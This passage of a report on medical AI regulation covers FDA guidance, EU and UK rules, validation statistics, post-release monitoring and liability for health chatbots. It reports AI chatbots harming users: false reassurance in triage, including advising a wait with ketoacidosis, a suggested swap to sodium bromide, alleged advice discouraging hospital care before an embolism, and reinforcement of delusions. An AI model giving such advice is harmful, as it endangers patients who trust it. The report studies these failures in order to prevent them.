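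That policy was easier to defend for a short questionnaire with fixed answers, because a tester can work through every path in it. A chatbot can receive any message and give different replies to the same one. Even a fixed questionnaire can miss an emergency, though, and that mistake is not low-risk for the patient.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

On 6 January 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on decision support, which it corrected later that month. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the previous version, from 2022, drew complaints that the FDA was adding conditions without a clear basis in the statute. One of those critics now chairs the Senate's health committee.

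The most important change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still considers a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction to be outside the exclusion, but it now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. This removes an incentive for developers to add poor alternatives to a good answer to avoid regulation.

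The FDA illustrates the limits with pairs of similar products:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still intends to regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

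The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", which could matter a great deal in diagnosis. One of the FDA's examples allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But software that has missed a serious possibility may also rate every alternative as improbable. A developer would need to test how often the software is right when it offers only one answer, and whether it still identifies rare, dangerous causes.

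The new guidance on wellness products replaced a 2019 version. It allows some wearables to estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose without meeting device requirements, as long as the product is non-invasive, low-risk and solely for wellness. The manufacturer must have validated any displayed value that looks like a clinical one. The manufacturer can't claim medical accuracy, and the product can't guide treatment.

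When a reading is outside the usual range, a wellness product may tell the user that a professional evaluation could help, but it can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or provide ongoing alerts to manage a condition. These limits discourage companies from selling a diagnostic device as a wellness product, but they mean that someone with a dangerously high blood pressure reading may receive only a vague suggestion. The FDA warns that inclusion under the wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

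On 7 January, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to another law firm's summary, Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). Three weeks later, the corrected decision-support guidance still listed the international version of the same document among the FDA's existing policies. A developer can reasonably keep using the document as a guide to good evidence, but should ask the FDA what it expects before running an expensive study.

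### A chatbot that disclaims diagnosis

Despite OpenAI's disclaimer, ChatGPT Health can tell a user whether to go to an emergency department. The FDA's statement about recommendations to patients seems to cover that advice. But the trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview.

A general chatbot should arguably be treated differently from a diagnostic product. People also use it for recipes and homework, and a medical encyclopedia or search engine can also alarm or reassure people. If every tool that could answer a health question counted as a medical device, the category would be enormous. This argument is weaker for a separate health product that draws on a user's medical records and tells them how urgently to seek care, and weaker still if the company's publicity describes successful triage.

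On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which includes language models. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper leaves open which functions are devices. Chatbot developers therefore have a good reason to ask the FDA whether their own product is a device, though they may have a commercial reason not to.

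If a product is a device, a disclaimer may also affect how risky the FDA considers it. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice to a patient any less directive. A tester could check this by giving users the same answer with and without the disclaimer and asking what they would do next. If someone with chest pain reads "this is probably muscular, but talk to your doctor" and decides to wait until Monday, the disclaimer has not prevented false reassurance.

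Conversations can also move from information to instruction. A user might begin by asking what causes breathlessness and end by asking, "So can I wait until tomorrow?" Answering yes is triage, even if the first answer was ordinary health information. Mondaq reports that the FDA is considering risk over whole conversations for this reason. Reading a chatbot's opening message and terms of use would not reveal this shift.

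### How the FDA might assess generative AI

According to the MedTech Dive report, more than 1,500 authorized devices had an AI component, but none used generative AI. A few generative products have "breakthrough" status, including tools that draft reports on chest X-rays. That status gives a developer more help and faster attention from the FDA, but it is not permission to sell the product.

The discussion paper proposes judging risk on two scales, one for how much the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and one for how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Software that explains what a cholesterol test measures would rank low on both, while software that decides without review that someone with chest pain can stay at home would rank high on both. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how positions on these scales would correspond to its three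 device classes or how much evidence each would require.

The FDA's approach to evaluation before release is partly inspired by how doctors qualify. A developer would test a product's competence on benchmarks, then confirm its performance in clinical settings. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists several possible ways to confirm this, including tests on past patients' information, review by clinicians and a clinical study. A developer could also run the product silently during real care, so that it produces answers but nobody acts on them.

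The analogy with doctors has limits. A licensing exam is only part of a doctor's assessment, and a new doctor then spends years treating patients under supervision. Exam questions also supply facts that a patient may leave out.

Under one proposal, developers would have to test the finished product as users will receive it, not just the underlying model, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. This would address a weakness in many published tests. Testing the finished product matters because instructions and answer formats greatly changed the results in the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

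Many developers build on another company's model and can't control when that company updates it. The FDA has suggested that model companies could voluntarily give it confidential information, which a manufacturer could refer to in its own device application. The FDA is also asking how manufacturers should detect and respond to updates. A contract that requires notice of updates would help, but the manufacturer would still need to repeat its emergency tests after each one.

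None of this is a requirement yet. FDA's page about the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. In November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments. Covington expects formal guidance to take months or years, since FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance several years later.

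### State, European and British rules

Who may practise medicine is mainly a matter for the states, so FDA permission does not settle it. Utah has used this power to let software renew prescriptions. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions independently, although licensed professionals can still use it for support. California prohibits AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. A chatbot can therefore face state restrictions even if the FDA does not regulate it.

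The European Union also considers intended use first, but its Medical Device Regulation has specific classes for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Such software is normally in Class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A product intended to decide whether people need emergency care could therefore face the strictest assessment. Every manufacturer also needs clinical evidence suited to the product's purpose and risk.

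The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which generally include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Training and test data will have to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. Manufacturers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits and stay alert to automation bias. This duty does not require a clinician to check every result.

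The United Kingdom has its own device regulations, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. In 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. A recommendation from NICE, such as the one for DERM, is a separate judgement about whether the NHS should use a product.

### What adequate validation contains

Legal permission and good evidence overlap, but a buyer can't assume that one guarantees the other. The international document on software evaluation separates three questions that developers often combine: whether the output is medically connected to the condition, whether the software produces it correctly and reliably, and whether it achieves its purpose in the patients who will use it. An X-ray reader can measure an area of the lung perfectly and still be useless if the measurement doesn't identify the disease.

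The developer should start with a fixed version of the product and a written plan that names the main measure, such as sensitivity for emergencies, and the minimum acceptable result. Otherwise, it can try several versions or thresholds and report whichever looks best. The test data should come from patients whose data the developer did not use for training, preferably at other hospitals. For a chatbot, the developer also needs to check whether the test cases were published online, since the underlying model may have learned the answers from them.

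A supplier should report results by patient group, because an average can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a tool is tested on 1,000 people with a disease, 100 of whom belong to a minority group. If it detects the disease in 828 of the 900 other patients (92%) but only 72 of the 100 in the minority group (72%), its overall sensitivity is still 90%. The groups should include age, sex and race, as well as patients for whom the tool is likely to fail, such as those with a collapsed lung but no chest drain. The supplier should also report the number of cases in each group.

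The next step is a prospective study, starting with a silent run if a mistake could cause serious harm. For a triage tool, doctors would judge each case without seeing the tool's answer, and researchers would then follow the patients, including those the tool classified as safe to stay at home. If 1% of users have an emergency, the study would need about 30,000 consultations to include the 300 emergencies required to rule out a miss rate above 1%.

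A silent run can't show whether users understand or follow the advice, so a later study has to include the intended users, as the Bean trial did. If the intended user is a radiologist, the study should measure the decisions the radiologist makes with the tool, not only the tool's answers.

Each hospital or health department also needs to test the tool locally before relying on it. A tuberculosis threshold that works in Dhaka may be wrong where there are fewer cases, and a note labeller may misread another hospital's abbreviations. A local test meant to find obvious faults can be smaller than the original study, but a small test can't establish that the tool rarely misses emergencies.

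The law may not require these steps for a surveillance labeller, but a health department should still check its labels on recent local records.

### What reporting guidelines require

Three guidelines help researchers publish the details that a reader needs to judge a study:

| Guideline | Type of study | Details it asks researchers to report |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Early clinical use of AI decision support | Who used the tool, how it fitted into their work, whether they followed its advice, and any errors or harm |
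| STARD-AI | Accuracy of an AI diagnostic test | Where the data came from, who was included, the reference standard, and how the test data were kept separate |
| CHART | Health advice from chatbots | The model and version, the prompts, when researchers used it, and how they judged the answers |

These are guidelines for writing up research, and following them does not mean a regulator has approved the product. A poor study can comply fully by describing its weaknesses clearly, which is still useful to a buyer. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported the results for each vignette, so readers could see that the 52% under-triage figure for ChatGPT Health came from only two scenarios.

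### Lighter or stricter rules

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the January changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The two lawyers found it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

Lighter rules can help patients if they let useful tools reach people who would otherwise get no care. They can also let a doctor use simple software, such as a tool that checks for drug interactions, without the delay and cost of FDA review. No developer can test every possible conversation before release, so requiring complete certainty would effectively ban medical chatbots. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

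Critics want more oversight of products now outside the system. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are one of the more dangerous health applications of generative AI. She welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring but said that current standards are too loose and that suppliers do not always keep their products working well. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health.

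Under the present rules, a company that sells an X-ray reader for radiologists has to deal with the FDA, while a company whose chatbot advises millions of people about chest pain may not have to. This is odd because the chatbot's users are less able than radiologists to recognise a mistake, and nobody reviews the answer. Exempting general information makes sense, but a disclaimer is a poor reason to exempt a product that regularly tells people how urgently they need care.

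Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards is more reasonable for some products than others. A hospital can compare an AI X-ray reader's results with later scans and diagnoses, so it has a fair chance of finding missed disease. A chatbot company usually doesn't know what happened to a user who stayed at home. Unless it can follow those users, monitoring can't make up for weak testing, and the company should have to show good sensitivity for emergencies before release.

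The FDA is already trying a version of this exchange in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real use without the usual prior authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The results will be much more informative if companies also follow patients who stop using the product, since those who got worse may be among the first to leave.

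## Finding harm after release

When a doctor wrongly sends a patient home, the next doctor can read the notes from that visit. If a chatbot gives the same advice, the conversation stays with the company and in the user's account, and the patient may not think to mention it later. If the patient stays at home, there may be no medical record of the episode.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, add that a fluent, confident answer gives users no sign that anything is wrong. Someone who was wrongly reassured may never connect a late diagnosis with the chatbot, and so may never complain. Their paper, published in *Nature Health*, is an argument and reports no new data.

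### The bromide poisoning

A 60-year-old man who had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online, and after three months he went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning. He was lucid enough to tell his doctors about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and they could not retrieve the conversation.

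This poisoning followed dietary advice. The man had not asked about a symptom, so the case is not an example of a missed diagnosis or false reassurance. Digital Trends reports that ChatGPT told him to swap table salt for sodium bromide, but his doctors never saw the reply, which may have been about some other use of bromide.

The case came to light partly because bromism is unusual. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* notes that it has not been common for decades, so doctors had reason to look for an explanation. A patient who arrives late with a heart attack would probably not prompt the same search, because people have always delayed going to hospital.

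### Proposals to reveal the harm, and their privacy costs

DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to access their own health conversations, so that a patient can show a doctor what the chatbot wrote. They also want a reporting system like the one for drug side effects, which collects separate reports so that people can spot patterns. Companies would have to disclose the exchanges they flag internally. Because a company that reports on itself decides what counts as harm, they also call for independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems people use. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access, but compliance has fallen well short of what the law requires.

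Another proposal is for chatbots to answer health questions only from sources that medical societies have vetted. This might have prevented the bromide poisoning, but it would help less with triage. ChatGPT Health sometimes identified diabetic ketoacidosis correctly and still advised waiting a day or two, which is an error of judgement rather than of sourcing.

These measures would let more people see what patients have typed about their illnesses. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge this and say that any rule must specify who gets access to what, and with what protections. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) recalls that NHS England closed Care.data, a programme to join up patients' records, in 2016 after up to 1.5 million people had opted out. Chatbot logs could be even more sensitive, because they can include worries that a patient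 has never told a doctor.

Removing all identifying details would protect patients but prevent anyone from finding out whether they later went to hospital. One compromise is to ask a random sample of users for consent and have an independent body link their conversations to their medical records. The company would receive only the results.

### Following people who were told to wait

For each consultation, a service should log the conversation, the advice, and the exact version of the model and its instructions. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) recommend version control and audit logs for this kind of monitoring in *AI Triage in Primary Care*. Without them, staff can't tell whether a missed emergency came from the current tool or from one they have already replaced.

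The service should then contact a random sample of the people it told to wait, perhaps after three days and again after two weeks, to ask whether they got worse and where they sought care. It should also check hospital and death records for everyone in the sample, because people who don't answer the phone may be in hospital.

A later emergency visit does not prove that the advice was wrong. The visit may have been for something unrelated, such as a broken wrist, or a mild illness may have become dangerous only after the conversation. Clinicians should therefore review the conversations that preceded emergency visits mixed with ones from people who recovered, without knowing the outcomes. They should also check whether the tool failed to ask an obvious question, because a conversation can look harmless when the decisive symptom never came up.

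A public health service can link these records more easily than a chatbot company can. But some ChatGPT users have connected their medical records, and OpenAI could ask them for permission to look for emergency visits after ChatGPT advised them to wait. The results could reveal serious faults, but they would not give a reliable overall miss rate because these users may differ from other users.

Few triage services have good earlier results to compare with their own. Alamoudi and colleagues describe a review of 22 AI triage studies, none of which tested the technology with real patient data in general practice.

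### How many people to follow

As in the vignette tests, a service that finds no missed emergencies among *n* people can put the upper 95% limit on the miss rate at about 3/*n*, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 people. If the service does find some misses, it needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

| Missed emergencies found | People needed to keep the upper limit at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
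| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

The service should fix the sample size in advance, because the limits no longer hold if it keeps adding people until the result looks good. It should also plan for more than 3,000 people. A tool that wrongly reassures only 1 person in 2,000 would still wrongly reassure at least one person in a sample of 3,000 about 78% of the time.

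Losing touch with even a few patients can change the measured miss rate. Suppose the service tries to follow 4,300 people, reaches 3,000 and finds no misses. If five of the other 1,300 were in intensive care after bad advice, the true miss rate among all 4,300 would be above 1 in 1,000.

This rate is a share of the people told to wait, not of all emergencies. In the earlier example of a million consultations, with 1% emergencies and a specificity of 80%, a tool could wrongly reassure fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people it told to wait and still miss almost 8% of emergencies. To show that a tool misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, a service would need about 3,000 emergencies with no misses. If 1% of users have an emergency, that means following about 300,000 people, including those the tool sent to hospital.

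### Patient groups, updates and stopping rules

To get separate results for small groups, the service should deliberately follow more people from those groups than a random sample would include. If 5% of users have limited English, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 150 of them, and finding no misses among 150 people rules out only a miss rate above 2%.

Alamoudi and colleagues suggest reviewing the model when a difference between groups exceeds a set limit, such as five percentage points in sensitivity. This is a useful trigger, but a five-point gap can easily arise by chance. Reliably detecting a difference between 90% and 85% sensitivity takes roughly 700 emergencies in each group.

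An update also weakens the evidence already collected, because follow-up of one version may not apply to the next. If a service follows 500 people a month and the model changes every three months, no version will have more than 1,500 follow-ups. Even with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 1 in 500. The service should therefore test each update before release on a fixed set of emergencies, including every real emergency that an earlier version missed.

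The service should also decide in advance what would make it stop using a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports similar advice to buyers of AI devices from Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI. He wants them to agree on how to notice failures and who has the authority to switch a device off. For example, a service that tolerates a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 could pause a tool at its seventh miss among 3,000 people. This rule would have about a 3% chance of pausing a tool exactly at the limit, and about a 79% chance of pausing one with three times that miss rate.

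Some events should lead to a pause sooner, such as a death that follows clearly dangerous advice or two similar misses soon after an update. The service also needs a replacement ready to use during a pause, such as a nurse phone line, because some users may have no other source of help.

### How a tool gets worse over time

A tool can become less accurate when different people start using it, even if nobody changes the tool. Alamoudi and colleagues report that online consultation requests to English GP practices rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025. Internet consultations have tended to attract younger, richer and more educated patients. As more people use them, a triage tool may receive more messages from older patients with several illnesses, or from people who describe symptoms in unfamiliar ways.

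An AI X-ray reader that relies on a shortcut in one machine's images may do worse when the hospital buys a different machine. A surveillance labeller can also fail when doctors adopt new abbreviations, an AI scribe changes the style of their notes, or a health department revises the definition of a disease. If the definition changes, staff also have to relabel the test records, or they will count labels that are correct under the new definition as errors.

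Alamoudi and colleagues warn that performance may decline in these ways but do not measure a decline in a triage tool. The evidence of decline is better for labelling software, where the Portuguese death-certificate model was about six percentage points less accurate on later deaths.

A service can watch for early signs of problems by tracking the weekly share of people told to wait, the mix of complaints and the share of images rejected as unreadable. A sudden change may have another cause, such as a flu outbreak, so it is a reason to check a fresh sample rather than proof that the tool has got worse. The counts can also miss harm, because the share told to wait can stay constant while the tool reassures the wrong people.

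### Incident reports and recalls

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too. These reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but nobody can calculate a miss rate from them without knowing how many failures went unreported and how often the device was used. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites federal inspector general data showing that about half of patient harm events go unreported. The share may be higher for diagnostic software, because a wrongly cleared scan looks like any other normal scan until someone finds the disease.

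Recall data have similar gaps. A manufacturer usually starts a recall after it discovers a fault, so a product with no recalls may be safe or may have had little monitoring, and several recalls may mean that the company looks harder for faults. Neither system covers consumer chatbots that regulators don't treat as devices.

Medical notes can also reveal harm. In *AI in Healthcare*, Reiter (2026) describes Olsen and others' study of Danish psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025. They found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for example by reinforcing delusions or mania. This is probably an undercount, because a case could appear only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. The study also doesn't measure how often chatbots delay care for physical illness, which is a different kind of harm.

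ECRI (2026) announced in December that it had an FDA contract to track AI devices in US hospitals, which may produce better data on them. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, test selected devices itself and publish a monitoring tool. The FDA has authorized more than 1,600 AI devices, so the project may cover only a small share of them. It will also do little to reveal harm from chatbots that people use at home. Separately, ECRI had already expanded its own problem-reporting network in August to include AI errors.

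### ECRI's hazard rankings

ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) ranked chatbot misuse first among ten hazards, ahead of a sudden loss of access to electronic systems. In one example, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place an electrode used in electrosurgery over a patient's shoulder blade, and the chatbot wrongly approved the position, which could cause burns. This was ECRI's own test and did not involve an injured patient.

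ECRI publishes a separate list of patient-safety concerns, which covers more than technology. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) ranked the risks and benefits of AI in diagnosis first and poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth. Both lists help hospitals decide what to examine, but they reflect expert judgements about priorities, so a first place does not mean that chatbots have injured more people than the hazards ranked below them. The 2027 technology list did not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

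### Lawsuits and liability

Lawsuits can reveal conversations that would otherwise stay private. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Scott Winters sued OpenAI in July 2026 over advice from the previous year. He alleges that ChatGPT treated his dizziness and unstable blood pressure as minor, suggested that he stay in a recliner, and said his condition would be serious only after eight to ten more episodes. A couple of weeks later, he had a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking arteries in the lungs). He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from going to hospital when he asked about tenderness in his groin hours before the embolism.

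These claims are untested, and they describe two kinds of harm. The reply to the groin question would be false reassurance if the clot had already formed and prompt treatment would have helped. According to the suit, one of Winters's doctors blamed his immobility for the embolism. If the doctor was right, the advice to stay still may have helped cause it. The complaint quotes ChatGPT's replies, so a court may be able to examine the conversation, which the doctors in the bromide case could not do.

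In a second case, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and gave him dosing instructions before he went to hospital with mental health problems (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT should never replace medical care, and under its terms, users rely on its output at their own risk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said disclaimers offer some protection, but that a chatbot's own statements can eventually contradict them.

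The law is unsettled on whether chatbot companies can avoid liability in other ways. Section 230, a US law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot's answers. In May 2026, a Munich court treated Google's AI search summaries as the company's own statements and rejected the argument that Google was not responsible because it told users to check the results. That ruling was preliminary and concerned false claims about publishers, not medical harm.

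DeVerna and colleagues want US lawmakers to remove any Section 230 protection for harmful AI health content and extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. Courts would then have to decide what standard a chatbot must meet, since it can't examine a patient but can ask questions and recommend urgent care. Liability would give companies a reason to test their products more carefully. It could also discourage them from looking for harm, because their monitoring records might help a patient sue. A law that extends liability should therefore also require monitoring.
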